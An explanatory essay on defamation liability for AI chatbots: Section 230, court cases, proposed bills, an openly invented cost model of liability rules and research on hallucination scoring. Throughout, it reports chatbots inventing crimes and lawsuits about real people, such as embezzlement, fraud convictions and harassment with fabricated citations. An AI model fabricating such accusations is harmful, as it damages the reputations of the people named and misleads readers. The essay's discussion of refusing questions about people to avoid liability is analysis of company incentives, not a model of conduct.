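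In *Google v Defteros* (2022), Australia's highest court, the High Court, considered whether a search engine publishes the articles it links to. George Defteros, a Melbourne lawyer, sued because a search for his name produced a link to an old newspaper article about his arrest on charges that prosecutors later dropped. The trial judge found that about 150 people had reached the article through Google and awarded him A$40,000. The High Court reversed this by five votes to two, holding that Google had helped people find the article but had not taken part in communicating its contents.

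The result in *Defteros* did not depend on the size of the audience. Defteros argued only that Google was responsible for the page behind the link, not that the words on its results page were themselves defamatory. A chatbot's answer contains the accusation itself. In an earlier South Australian case, *Google v Duffy* (2017), the court held Google responsible for defamatory extracts it left in its results after a complaint, and an AI-written answer is even less like a bare link than those extracts were. *Defteros* would help a chatbot company if its chatbot accurately linked to a defamatory article without repeating the allegation. It would help Google much less in a case like the Aachen doctor's, where the linked articles were about someone else.

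### Frederick Riehl's chat in other courts

If Riehl and Walters had lived in London or Melbourne, Walters would probably still have lost, and more quickly. A judge could have accepted that OpenAI published the embezzlement story to Riehl, then dismissed the claim because Riehl learned the truth and thought no worse of his friend. The judge would not have needed to decide how a reasonable reader understands a disclaimer or whether OpenAI had been careless. English and Australian claimants do not normally have to prove fault, so the harm requirement partly serves to limit claims, as the negligence and actual malice requirements do in the United States.

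American libel law has no general equivalent of England's serious harm requirement. In states that allow libel claims without proof of a specific loss, a plaintiff who proves publication, falsity and fault may have a valid claim even if it is worth only one dollar. In England the same claim would fail, and the plaintiff would usually have to pay much of the other side's legal costs.

If Walters had wanted only to stop the accusation, he might have done best in Germany. A German court would not have required him to show that Riehl believed it. OpenAI could have argued that the accusation did not reappear when both men re-entered the prompts the next day, but Google lost in Munich with much the same argument.

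## Whether Section 230 protects chatbot answers in the United States

Google lost in the Munich court after arguing that it was only displaying other people's information. In the United States, a similar argument can be a complete defence under Section 230, a federal statute that Congress passed in 1996. Someone defamed in a Facebook post, for example, can sue the person who wrote it but not Meta. If the statute also covers text that a chatbot generates, an AI company could win even if it admitted that its chatbot gave an employer a false accusation about a job applicant, that the applicant lost the job because of it and that its engineers had been careless. By early December 2026 no court appeared to have decided whether the statute protects a chatbot's answer about a person, although judges had come close in cases about Meta's advertising tools.

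### What the statute covers

Under subsection (c)(1) of *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996), no provider or user of an "interactive computer service" may "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of "information provided by another information content provider". Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" that people receive online.

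A chatbot almost certainly counts as an interactive computer service. The term covers Facebook, Google and Amazon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a briefing for members of Congress. A libel suit plainly treats the company as a publisher or speaker, even if only one person saw the answer. The dispute is therefore about who provided the information. The statute's words "in part" weaken AI companies' defense, because a company that helped to create a statement is not protected merely because somebody else helped too.

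Courts have worked out what counts as helping mostly in cases about websites. *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) involved a roommate-matching site where users could describe the person they wanted in an open text box. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Section 230 protected the site for what users wrote there, even if some of it was discriminatory. But the site had also built search and email systems that filtered listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children. Section 230 did not protect the site for those systems, because they contributed materially to the alleged discrimination. Under this "material contribution" test, which a number of other courts have adopted, a company loses protection if it is partly responsible for what makes the content unlawful, but not merely for displaying it.

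### Three answers about a builder

Suppose a local blog falsely reports that a builder took a customer's deposit and never started work. A homeowner then asks a chatbot about the builder.

If the chatbot searches the web and quotes the blog's sentence word for word, Section 230 should protect the company because the blogger provided the information. The builder would have to sue the blogger. Volokh points out that courts have protected even people who deliberately paste someone else's text into their own posts, provided the author meant it for the internet.

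If the chatbot accurately summarises the blog in new words, the result is much less certain. Volokh argues against immunity on the grounds that AI programs compose their output rather than merely quote other people, which would make the company at least partly responsible for the summary. The company could reply that the blogger supplied everything that makes the summary defamatory, and cite *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*. In that case, a man sued over a Google search result that wrongly suggested he had been involved in a child indecency case. A federal appeals court held that Google kept its immunity because it had performed only "automated editorial acts" on other people's text, such as removing spaces and changing the font. Rewriting a whole post changes it much more than that. Still, the accusation would be the blogger's, so an accurate summary of a false source probably has a better chance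 of protection than any other text a model composes.

Suppose a homeowner types only a builder's name, and the chatbot answers that he went to prison for fraud, though nobody has ever written anything bad about him. The accusation appears in neither the training text nor the homeowner's prompt, so it is hard to identify "another" provider of it, as Section 230 requires. Volokh compares this to a person who copies each word of a defamatory post from a different web page but has still written the post. If Section 230 protected the company, the builder would have nobody to sue.

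Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, an opinion article that uses Wolf River Electric's case, argues that a company cannot excuse itself by saying its chatbot "remixed" existing information if the plaintiff proves that the falsehood did not exist before the chatbot produced it. Wolf River has decent evidence of this for the summary its employees found in September 2024, since it says none of the four linked pages reported a lawsuit against it. This could be harder to prove for later summaries, because a Reddit user had repeated the story by February 2025. Google could say that a summary from March had a human source, even if Google's software had started the rumour.

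Bing's answer about Jeffery Battle fell between an accurate summary and an invention. Its information about the two men was true, and only the combination was defamatory. The Congressional Research Service compares such combined claims to *FTC v. Accusearch*, about a website that sold confidential telephone records. The site had bought the records from researchers, but a federal appeals court held that it was responsible for developing "the specific content that was the source of the alleged liability". Microsoft could have cited *O'Kroley*, where the false suggestion also came from the way software presented other people's text. But a search extract visibly comes from someone's page, whereas Bing produced a sentence that no page contained. The case went to arbitration, so no judge had to choose between the two precedents.

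One chatbot answer can include a quotation, a summary and an invention, so a court may have to assess each statement separately. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) places AI products on a spectrum from search engines that retrieve text to creative engines, with immunity less likely toward the creative end.

### The case against immunity

Most scholars who have written on the subject think Section 230 will not protect newly generated text. Henderson and his co-authors reach that conclusion. So does Matt Perault, a technology policy researcher, who argued in 2023 that language models draft and develop text much as the statute describes. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) describes a scholarly consensus that language models are not platforms and should not have platforms' defences.

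The two politicians who wrote Section 230 agree that it does not protect content a chatbot creates. One of them, former Republican congressman Chris Cox, said in 2023 that when ChatGPT creates content that someone later challenges as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense", according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026). In an interview for Marketplace's *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn’t protect AI chatbots*, Cox discussed a real example in which ChatGPT accused a law professor of sexually harassing a student and cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. He said the statute "clearly would not protect that".

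Democratic Senator Ron Wyden said at an event in February 2026 that Section 230 "should not protect AI companies over claims about the content they generate" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He had earlier said outright that chatbots have no such protection, in a statement about Grok's sexualised images quoted in Gizmodo's *Section 230 Doesn't Cover Elon Musk's Ass*. But he also told the Oregon broadcaster KLCC (2026) that he would like the law's coverage of AI tools clarified, which suggests he is not sure judges will agree with him.

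Judges may give little weight to either man's view, because they interpret the words Congress passed, not what two of its members thought decades later. But Cox's opinion predates this dispute. In an essay for the Center for Growth and Opportunity (2022), he wrote that under the statute's basic principle, people are liable for illegal content they create, and platforms that are "complicit" in creating it are not protected.

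Justice Neil Gorsuch made the best-known judicial comment on this question in February 2023, during oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations of terrorist videos. He suggested that AI-written poetry and polemics go beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content, so Section 230 does not protect them. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* cites his remarks as a sign that chatbots would not have immunity. But Gorsuch made the remarks while questioning a lawyer, and the justices decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

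Gorsuch took those four verbs from subsection (f)(4), which lists things software can do while its provider still counts as an interactive computer service. "Digest" is useful to AI companies because summarising a web page can fairly be described as digesting it. However, the list only helps show what kind of service a company runs. Roommates.com was also an interactive computer service, but it lost its protection for the parts of the site that contributed to discrimination.

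### The case for immunity

Jess Miers, then a lawyer at a technology trade group, made the fullest early argument for immunity in March 2023. She wrote that ChatGPT was "entirely driven by third-party input", because it produced nothing without a user's prompt and relied on text that other people had put online. Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill* called her case convincing and expressed surprise that Wyden and Cox disagreed.

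Her description of ChatGPT is accurate, but it also fits a human ghostwriter, who waits for a client's instructions, draws on years of reading other people's work, and still helps to create the book.

Autocomplete is a better comparison. Two federal trial courts have held that Section 230 protects search engines from claims that their suggested search terms were defamatory. One plaintiff objected that a search engine suggested adding "Levitra", the name of an impotence drug, to searches for her name. The judges reasoned that such suggestions show only that other websites and users have connected the name with the term. A language model also predicts which words are likely to come next, so a company could argue that its chatbot is a longer form of autocomplete.

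But the reasoning in those cases depends on someone else having made the connection. ChatGPT's story about Mark Walters did not show that anybody had linked him with embezzlement. Volokh makes the same distinction when he treats some autocomplete suggestions as quotations of what users have typed. On Google's page about Wolf River, Section 230 could well protect the suggested search "Wolf River Electric lawsuit update today", if it reflected what people had typed, but not the AI summary confirming that a lawsuit existed.

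A company could also argue that a language model is a neutral tool because the same process produces both lawful and defamatory answers. The Second Circuit accepted a version of this argument for Facebook's algorithms, which match users with other users' posts according to objective factors. But users had written those posts. Treating every subject alike doesn't show that a model's output came from someone else.

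Reason raises the possibility that the chatbot itself could be the other information content provider, since Google can't predict each of Gemini's answers. But the definition of an information content provider covers a "person or entity", and a chatbot is hard to fit into either category. The argument would also make the company immune and leave the plaintiff with only a computer program to sue.

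Spence Purnell of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes a compromise in the James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025). He would treat AI companies as protected intermediaries by default, because he thinks liability for everything a model generates could destroy the technology. A company would lose protection only if its model invented a specific accusation without the user prompting it to, the victim suffered actual harm, and the company failed to act within a reasonable time after the victim told it exactly which prompt and output were involved.

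Walters could not have met those conditions, since he had not warned OpenAI or suffered any harm. Starbuck might meet them for some outputs if his lawyers' letters were detailed enough. The proposal's weakness is that Section 230 has no requirement of notice or harm. A later complaint cannot change whether a company created a statement. Purnell calls his test one possible fit with existing doctrine, but it looks more like a good draft for a new law.

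ITIF, a technology policy think tank, asked Congress in *Generative AI Is the Next Challenge for Section 230* (2023) to expand the statute to cover AI-generated content. Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, has changed her mind about whether the existing text protects chatbot answers. She told *Reason* that developers are "at least partial 'creators'" of what their chatbots produce and so fall outside the statute, and that AI will eventually need its own kind of immunity. She still opposes a rule that Section 230 never applies to generative AI, because AI tools also rank, select and lightly edit other people's material, activities the statute has traditionally protected.

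### If the user wrote the answer, who read it?

OpenAI argued in *Walters* that Frederick Riehl was the author of ChatGPT's output. That argument could also support Section 230 immunity, because the output would then come from "another information content provider," as the statute requires. But if Riehl were the author, no third party would have received the accusation, so the claim would fail for lack of publication and OpenAI would not need the statute.

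A company can instead argue that the information in an answer came from websites in the training text. The user is then a third party, so the company is relying on Section 230 to excuse a publication that would otherwise count. Lawyers can plead both arguments as alternatives, but each needs different evidence. OpenAI would emphasise Riehl's prompts to argue that he was the author, whereas to attribute the answer to a website it would need to find a page accusing Walters of embezzlement, and there is no sign that one existed.

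The user's role would matter more if Riehl had printed the accusation on AmmoLand. His readers would have been third parties regardless of who wrote the accusation, and it would have helped OpenAI to argue that Riehl had published his own content with its help. The words "in part" in Section 230 would still have weakened that argument, because Riehl had typed neither Walters's name nor anything about theft.

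Some users supply the accusation themselves. If a man tells a chatbot that his neighbour stole his bicycle and asks it to turn this into a formal letter, the letter repeats his own claim. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley think a model that reuses a prompt like this behaves more like a platform. The company's immunity would be fairly secure, but it hardly needs immunity while the letter stays in the chat, because the only reader is the man who made the accusation and already believed it.

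Leading questions are harder because the user supplies part of the claim. Someone who asks how many victims Robby Starbuck had is supplying the idea that there were victims, but not the names and details in the reply. Eric Goldman has suggested that the law might treat the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators", a status without clear precedent. Under the wording of Section 230, a user's contribution does not seem to be enough to protect the company. But Miers thinks it is hard to justify holding a developer liable when it has built reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them. A court could also reject liability without relying on Section 230, by finding that the developer was not negligent or that a plaintiff who deliberately prompted the false statement had consented to it.

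### Which companies have raised the defence

Google invoked Section 230 in its answer to Wolf River's complaint, but not in its motion to dismiss Starbuck's, where it disputed publication, actual malice and injury. The Congressional Research Service noted in December 2023 that neither OpenAI nor Microsoft had raised Section 230 in the *Walters* and *Battle* cases. Judge Cason's reasons for ruling in OpenAI's favour did not include it. An expert told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, had also not relied on it in a lawsuit over its product, and took this as a sign that companies doubt the defence would work.

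That inference is reasonable but not certain. A company may prefer to win on easier grounds, and Google may still raise the statute against Starbuck later. Arguing that an answer is someone else's information also conflicts with the free speech argument that it is the company's own expression, though Google pleaded both Section 230 and the First Amendment against Wolf River. Google could reduce the conflict by relying on users' right to receive information, which Volokh considers the strongest reason for constitutional protection of AI output.

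### Rulings on Meta's advertising tools

The closest thing to a ruling on chatbot answers is *Bouck v. Meta*, decided in federal court in California on 24 March 2026. Fraudsters had used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to draw people into WhatsApp groups, where the fraudsters persuaded them to buy shares in a Chinese company that soon became nearly worthless. The investors sued Meta, partly because its Advantage+ Creative tool uses generative AI to write variations of an advertiser's text. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) quotes his opinion at length.

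Seeborg described an experiment in which a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an advertisement about making 10 percent a week. The tool repeated that claim and added new lines about escaping a life "paycheck to paycheck" with "our proven system". Meta said its tools were neutral and that the fraudsters had supplied the offending content. Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced the new language without their "inspiration", but wrote that the language was "still the creation of Meta".

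On the same day, Seeborg reached the opposite result in *Suddeth v. Meta*, brought by two financial advisers whose faces had appeared in similar advertisements. They complained that Meta's algorithms had shown the advertisements to more people, not that its AI had written them, and Seeborg held that Section 230 barred the claim. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) suggests one reading of *Bouck*, in which the statute may protect text a model copies from its sources or its user, but not new text. The advisers amended their complaint, and Meta asked the court in May to dismiss it, again citing Section 230, according to *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* (The Next Web, 2026).

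If *Bouck* is right, an invented accusation in a chatbot's answer should fall outside Section 230 even more clearly. The fraudsters asked for an advertisement promising implausible profits, while Riehl supplied little more than a web address. But the decision comes from one trial judge, who was assuming that the investors' allegations were true. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), another judge in the same district refused to dismiss a businessman's claim over fake cryptocurrency advertisements, partly because of how Meta's tools combined and optimised material from advertisers. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, nonetheless call *Bouck* unprecedented within the Ninth Circuit, because it treats a platform as the possible creator of unlawful text that its AI wrote for someone else.

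In June, however, Seeborg dismissed the investors' case because a federal statute bars certain state-law suits over false statements in securities sales. Their argument that Meta had helped write the false statements got them past Section 230 but brought their case under the securities statute. A defamation plaintiff does not face that problem, because showing that the company created the accusation also helps show that the company was the speaker. Such a plaintiff is more likely to have difficulty proving fault.

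Losing a Section 230 motion has also become more expensive. The Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* in August 2026 that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it immunity. Cope (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that companies would face long and costly lawsuits before they could use the protection. An AI company denied immunity would probably have to go through discovery, including any search of its logs for people who had read the accusation. The ruling does not govern the Starbuck or Wolf River cases, which are in state courts.

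### Proposals in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act in 2023 to exclude generative AI from the statute's protection. Blumenthal said in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, published by Hawley's office, that AI companies should take responsibility for their products without that protection. Congress did not pass the bill. Reason would leave the details to the courts and opposes a blanket exclusion because the user's role and the developer's safeguards vary from case to case.

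KLCC reported in February 2026 that members of both chambers had introduced nearly identical bills called the Algorithm Accountability Act. These would narrow Section 230 for certain social media platforms, which is a separate issue from whether it covers a chatbot's own text. Two proposals from late 2025 would go further. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would let people sue AI developers under product liability rules, and a proposal from Durbin and Senator Lindsey Graham would repeal Section 230. None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026.

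Excluding AI from Section 230 would probably change little for the builder whom a chatbot falsely calls a convicted fraudster, because the statute is unlikely to protect the company now. It would matter more if the chatbot had accurately quoted the blog, because the exclusion would let the builder sue the AI company as well as the blogger. He would still have to prove publication, fault and harm. A product liability law might help someone who is the only reader of a false answer, because a defective design claim need not depend on publication. But the law would have to cover distress or risk to reputation.

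## How each rule would change what developers do about false answers

A product liability law could compensate people whom a chatbot falsely accuses. It could also give companies a reason to prevent false accusations, because they would expect to pay for them. But making a model more accurate is expensive, and there are cheaper ways to avoid paying. A company can add a warning, have the chatbot refuse questions about private people, or block the names of people who complain. It can also keep fewer logs, which makes it harder to prove that anyone read an answer.

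What a company chooses will depend heavily on the legal rule. Six possible rules have come up in the cases and the scholarship:

- A private output is never a publication.
- A disclaimer defeats any claim.
- The company is liable only if it lets its chatbot repeat a falsehood after someone has reported it.
- The company is liable for negligence, meaning that it failed to adopt a reasonable safer design.
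- The company is strictly liable, so it pays however careful it was.
- The company has a duty under the GDPR to keep personal data accurate.

### An invented example

Suppose a chatbot receives ten million queries a year that name private people (all figures here are invented). One answer in a thousand contains a damaging falsehood, and each falsehood is about a different person. Third parties believe 30 percent of these falsehoods, and each one they believe causes an average of $2,000 in harm.

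- 10,000,000 × 0.1% = 10,000 damaging falsehoods
- 10,000 × 30% = 3,000 that a third party believes
- 3,000 × $2,000 = $6 million of harm, or $0.60 a query

The company's engineers can halve the number of falsehoods for $2 million a year.

Under strict liability, if every victim sues and collects, the company owes $6 million without the fix and $3 million with it. That saving is more than the fix costs, so the company has a financial reason to make the fix.

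But if the company earned only $0.05 a query, or $500,000 in total, it would lose $5.5 million a year without the fix and $4.5 million with it. If the chatbot refused these questions, the company would give up the $500,000 and owe nothing. Refusing stays cheaper than fixing until revenue reaches $0.50 a query.

That could be a bad result for everyone else. If each answer is worth a dollar to users, the service produces $10 million of value a year. Subtracting the cost of the fix and the remaining harm leaves $5 million. The company would still shut the service down, because it pays for all the harm and collects only a twentieth of the benefit.

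Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley reject strict liability in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* because they think it could shut down a promising industry. Judge Cason also declined to impose it in *Walters*, and lawyers at Benesch think other courts will be just as reluctant.

### Rules under which the company owes nothing

OpenAI asked for the opposite rule in *Walters* when it argued that it had published nothing. If a private output is never a publication, the invented company owes nothing with or without the fix, so it has no legal reason to spend the $2 million, add warnings, refuse questions or delete logs.

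A developer might still improve the chatbot to please its customers. That motive is weaker for false accusations than for most errors, because the person accused is usually not the customer, and a customer who believes the accusation has no reason to complain.

A rule that disclaimers defeat every claim has almost the same effect, except that the company must first write a disclaimer. In January 2025, before *Walters* was decided, Calvert warned in *Suing OpenAI for ChatGPT-Produced Defamation* (2025) that letting a business escape liability gives it no incentive to improve its product. But after Cason ruled for OpenAI, he argued in AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) that her decision encourages companies to warn users and work on reducing errors, and encourages journalists to check chatbot answers.

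His earlier worry seems more justified. Since the lack of defamatory meaning was enough to defeat Walters's claim, a company that expects to win on its warnings doesn't need to show that it tried to reduce false answers. The ruling encourages better models only if some courts find the warnings insufficient.

Warnings can still reduce harm. If a clearer one cut the share of readers who believe a falsehood from 30 to 20 percent, harm in the example would fall from $6 million to $4 million at almost no cost. But under this rule the company needs a warning that satisfies a judge, even if readers ignore it. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* gives reasons to doubt that readers pay attention to warnings. Lawyers have filed ChatGPT's invented citations in court despite the warnings, and OpenAI's 2023 app store listing advertised "Instant Answers". The article also points out that as errors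 become rarer, each one will surprise users more, even if the warning stays the same.

A warning attached to a particular claim, such as a note that the chatbot found no source for a conviction, would probably help more than a general warning below every answer. A court could encourage specific warnings by giving weight only to those that would have changed how a reader understood the accusation.

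### Liability after notice

Eugene Volokh proposes a middle course in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*. A company seldom knows in advance whom its chatbot will defame. But suppose R.R., whom ChatGPT falsely described as pleading guilty to wire fraud, writes to OpenAI. He explains that ChatGPT's quotation does not appear in the publication it cited and that there is no record of a prosecution. An employee can confirm this with a couple of database searches. If OpenAI then lets ChatGPT keep repeating the story, it acts with actual malice because it knows the story is probably false.

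To stop the repetition, the company could leave the model unchanged and have a separate program check each answer against a table of known falsehoods before the user sees it. Because the wording varies, the program would sometimes remove a harmless mention of R.R. and sometimes miss a reworded accusation. Volokh thinks this is acceptable, since the law would require only reasonable steps. Anyone who worked hard to get around the filter would probably know not to trust the result.

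Volokh anticipates the objection that such filtering is too difficult. He notes that OpenAI was advertising a model that scored near the 90th percentile on the bar exam, and argues that the company should have to prove that it cannot check whether an answer puts one person's name next to a mention of an embezzlement conviction. He also compares AI companies to bookshops, which do not write the books they sell but can be liable for a book once someone tells them it is libellous.

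He would not make the company investigate real disputes. If a credible newspaper reports an accusation and the person accused denies it, the chatbot could keep describing the report accurately. Without that limit, people could use complaints to remove true information about themselves. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley say this has already happened with copyright takedown requests.

In the example, suppose it costs $100 to check a complaint and block the falsehood. Even if all 3,000 victims complain, the company spends only $300,000. The $2 million fix would halve the number of complaints and save only $150,000, so the company would lose money by making it. Blocking is a good way to stop a falsehood from being repeated, but victims complain only after they have been harmed, so they bear the first $6 million of harm themselves. The parties may also disagree about what a notice covered, as they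 do over Starbuck's letters to Google.

A rule based on what the company knows can also discourage it from looking for false answers. A company that tests its chatbot on thousands of names may discover false accusations it would then have to block, while a competitor that waits for complaints has fewer to deal with. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley worry that developers will avoid learning what their models say or why, and they argue that trying in good faith to remove false statements should not increase a company's liability.

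### Negligence and a safer design

Before Cason ruled, New York University's Technology Law and Policy Clinic suggested another approach to her in a brief that supported neither side, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic* (Musser, Wang and Karr, 2024). The clinic thought almost every chatbot would be found at fault under Walters's theory and excused under OpenAI's.

They borrowed a test from product liability law. A plaintiff would have to identify a "reasonable alternative design" that was technically feasible and marketable when the company designed its product. In Walters's case, they thought the court should ask whether he had identified a design that would have prevented the output about him. Such designs might include training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which Anthropic was doing in 2022, or having it reason step by step before answering, as OpenAI's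 o1 did in 2024.

The clinic compared a chatbot after release to an employee whom the company supervises. A company could be negligent if it could control the answers, for example with filters, and failed to do so. Ignoring credible notice of false answers could amount to actual malice. The clinic relied on *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), in which a newspaper had refused to listen to tapes that would have undermined its story.

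In the invented example, the fix costs $2 million and prevents $3 million of harm, so a court would probably consider it reasonable. Without it, the company owes only for the $3 million of harm that the fix would have prevented, which is half the total. With it, the company owes nothing, and the victims bear the remaining $3 million. The fix saves the company money, as it does under strict liability, but the company can afford to keep answering once it earns $0.20 a query, rather than the $0.50 it would need under that rule.

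At $0.05 a query, refusing is still cheaper than answering. A plaintiff might argue that refusing was the reasonable design, since it would have prevented $6 million of harm for $500,000 of lost revenue. A judge could reject that argument by counting the answers' value to users, but someone would have to estimate that value in dollars.

It is also unclear who would bring these cases. The clinic acknowledges that its test may require more expert evidence, and someone who lost $2,000 would not hire an expert to recover it. The test would work better for a business with large losses, such as Wolf River Electric. Courts also look partly at what competitors do, so no company has much legal reason to be the first to adopt a better design.

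Volokh expects even negligence liability to make chatbots say less about people. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, he warns that companies will have to defend weak claims as well as strong ones and that juries will struggle to judge between opposing experts. A newspaper reporter can be less cautious when writing about a senator, who must prove actual malice to win a libel suit. A chatbot may not reliably recognise public figures, so the company may soften its answers about senators too.

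Volokh adds that AI companies might be unable to buy insurance. OpenAI, which had raised more than $10 billion when he wrote in 2023, could cover its own losses, but a start-up might not enter the market. He takes these costs seriously but doesn't treat them as decisive, because the law makes other industries pay for the injuries their designs cause. Negligent-design claims might still exclude harm to reputation, on the ground that a false statement does less harm than a car crash.

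Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley propose an objective test that would protect developers that used standard practices for reducing false statements. One such practice would be to avoid using a purely generative model in a product presented as a way to find things on the internet. This test would give companies more certainty, and courts would no longer have to determine anyone's state of mind, which makes sense for software. But the actual malice requirement comes from the Supreme Court's reading of the First Amendment, so Congress could not simply remove it from cases brought by public figures.

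The idea of judging the statement instead of the speaker's intentions is older than ChatGPT. *Truthful AI* (Owain Evans et al., 2021) proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning, roughly, false statements that a system could feasibly have recognised as too likely to be wrong. It also discussed which institutions might enforce such a standard. The standard would cover false statements about chemistry as well as people, and would apply whether or not anyone was harmed.

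### A duty of accuracy

The GDPR's accuracy principle applies whether or not anyone believes the false answer, so in the example it covers all 10,000 damaging falsehoods, as well as harmless errors.

The cost to the company depends mostly on the regulator. Article 83 of the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the accuracy principle. A company that saw a one-in-five chance of a $15 million fine would expect to lose $3 million. The fix would save more than it cost if it removed that risk, but it only halves the errors, and no regulator has yet decided how much a chatbot company must do to comply.

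Warnings help the company much less here. Filtering out names or refusing to discuss private people would help more, if the regulator accepts either measure as enough.

The table shows what the company would pay if every victim came forward, and its cheapest response if it earns $0.05 a query.

| Rule | Cost without the fix | Cost with the fix, excluding its $2 million price | Does the fix pay? | Cheapest response |
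|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never a publication | $0 | $0 | No | Change nothing |
| Disclaimers defeat claims | About $0 | About $0 | No | Add a warning |
| Liability after notice | $300,000 | $150,000 | No | Block reported falsehoods |
| Negligence | $3 million | $0 | Yes | Refuse to answer |
| Strict liability | $6 million | $3 million | Yes | Refuse to answer |
| GDPR accuracy duty | Depends on fines and claims | Probably less | Only if it saves over $2 million | Probably filter or refuse |

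### Victims who never find out

In reality, most victims would never learn of the answer, because it appears in someone else's chat. If only 2 percent do, the company expects to pay $120,000 under strict liability instead of $6 million. The fix would still cost $2 million but save only $60,000. Refusing to answer would avoid the $120,000 of liability but give up $500,000 of revenue. The company's cheapest choice is therefore to leave the chatbot as it is, although the harm has not changed.

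The company starts refusing questions once about 8 percent of victims collect, because refusing is then cheaper than doing nothing. The fix becomes cheaper than doing nothing only at 67 percent, and even then it costs more than refusing. With revenue of $0.05 a query, the fix is never the best choice, however many people sue.

The example understates the case for the fix because it counts only the benefit to people whom the chatbot describes. A real improvement in accuracy usually improves answers on other subjects too, and the company can spread the cost across all its customers.

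Courts could make up for the missing claims by awarding more to each successful plaintiff. If one victim in fifty sues over a $2,000 injury, the company pays for all the harm only if each plaintiff receives $100,000. American law sometimes allows punitive damages but restricts them, and a plaintiff with a small loss would be paid mainly for harm done to other people.

A better remedy might be for the company to search its logs for accusations of crime against named people, check the suspicious ones and tell the victims. But those logs would also be the victims' evidence, so the company would gain more from deleting the logs under a rule that made it pay more for each proven reader.

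Other rules would affect which records a company keeps. If disclaimers defeat claims, the company will want to record which warnings each user saw. Under a negligence rule, it will want to keep its test results as evidence of care, but not necessarily the chats. The GDPR bars companies from keeping personal data longer than necessary, which gives them a good reason to delete conversations. A company that deletes them may be unable to tell Arve Hjalmar Holmen who else received the story about his children.

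American courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit, so a company that receives a complaint can't safely delete the related chats. This doesn't help a plaintiff who needs chats the company deleted months earlier under an ordinary retention policy. No developer appears to have said publicly that it shortened its retention period to avoid defamation claims.

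### What developers' tests reward

Developers also respond to the tests they use to compare models, and those tests may affect false answers more than the courts have so far. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests encourage guessing. A correct answer typically scores one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. A model with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, and nothing by answering "I don't know". The researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but might still rank it below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

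Private people are especially exposed to false answers, because a model can't work out a stranger's birthday from patterns in its training text the way it can learn spelling. The paper shows that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should be expected to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. A model faces a similar problem when someone asks it whether a little-known person has a criminal record.

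Kalai and colleagues would change how tests are scored. A test's instructions could limit the model to answering only when it is more than 90 percent confident, with nine points deducted for a wrong answer and one awarded for a right answer. Guessing would then raise the expected score only above that threshold. Strict liability works like a much harsher version of the same penalty. In the invented example, the company would rather not answer because an answer earns $0.05 and a damaging falsehood costs $600 on average (30 percent of $2,000), 12,000 times as much.

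OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper, compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |

The older o4-mini scores higher if only right answers count. The newer model's share of right answers was two percentage points lower, but its share of wrong answers was forty-nine points lower. The models differ in other ways, so the extra caution may not explain the whole improvement. Still, judging by these figures, a developer may not have to choose between answering everything and refusing every question about people. A model that can detect when it is guessing can mostly limit its refusals to questions it would have got wrong.

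The clinic told Cason that many computer scientists consider hallucinations an inherent feature of these systems. Less than four months after her ruling, OpenAI wrote that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. A future plaintiff could cite that statement and the SimpleQA figures as evidence of a feasible alternative design. This evidence would be less useful in a case about a 2023 model, because the design must have been feasible at the time.

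### Measuring false statements about people

The invented example assumes that 0.1 percent of answers about private people contain a damaging falsehood. No published figure shows whether that is roughly right.

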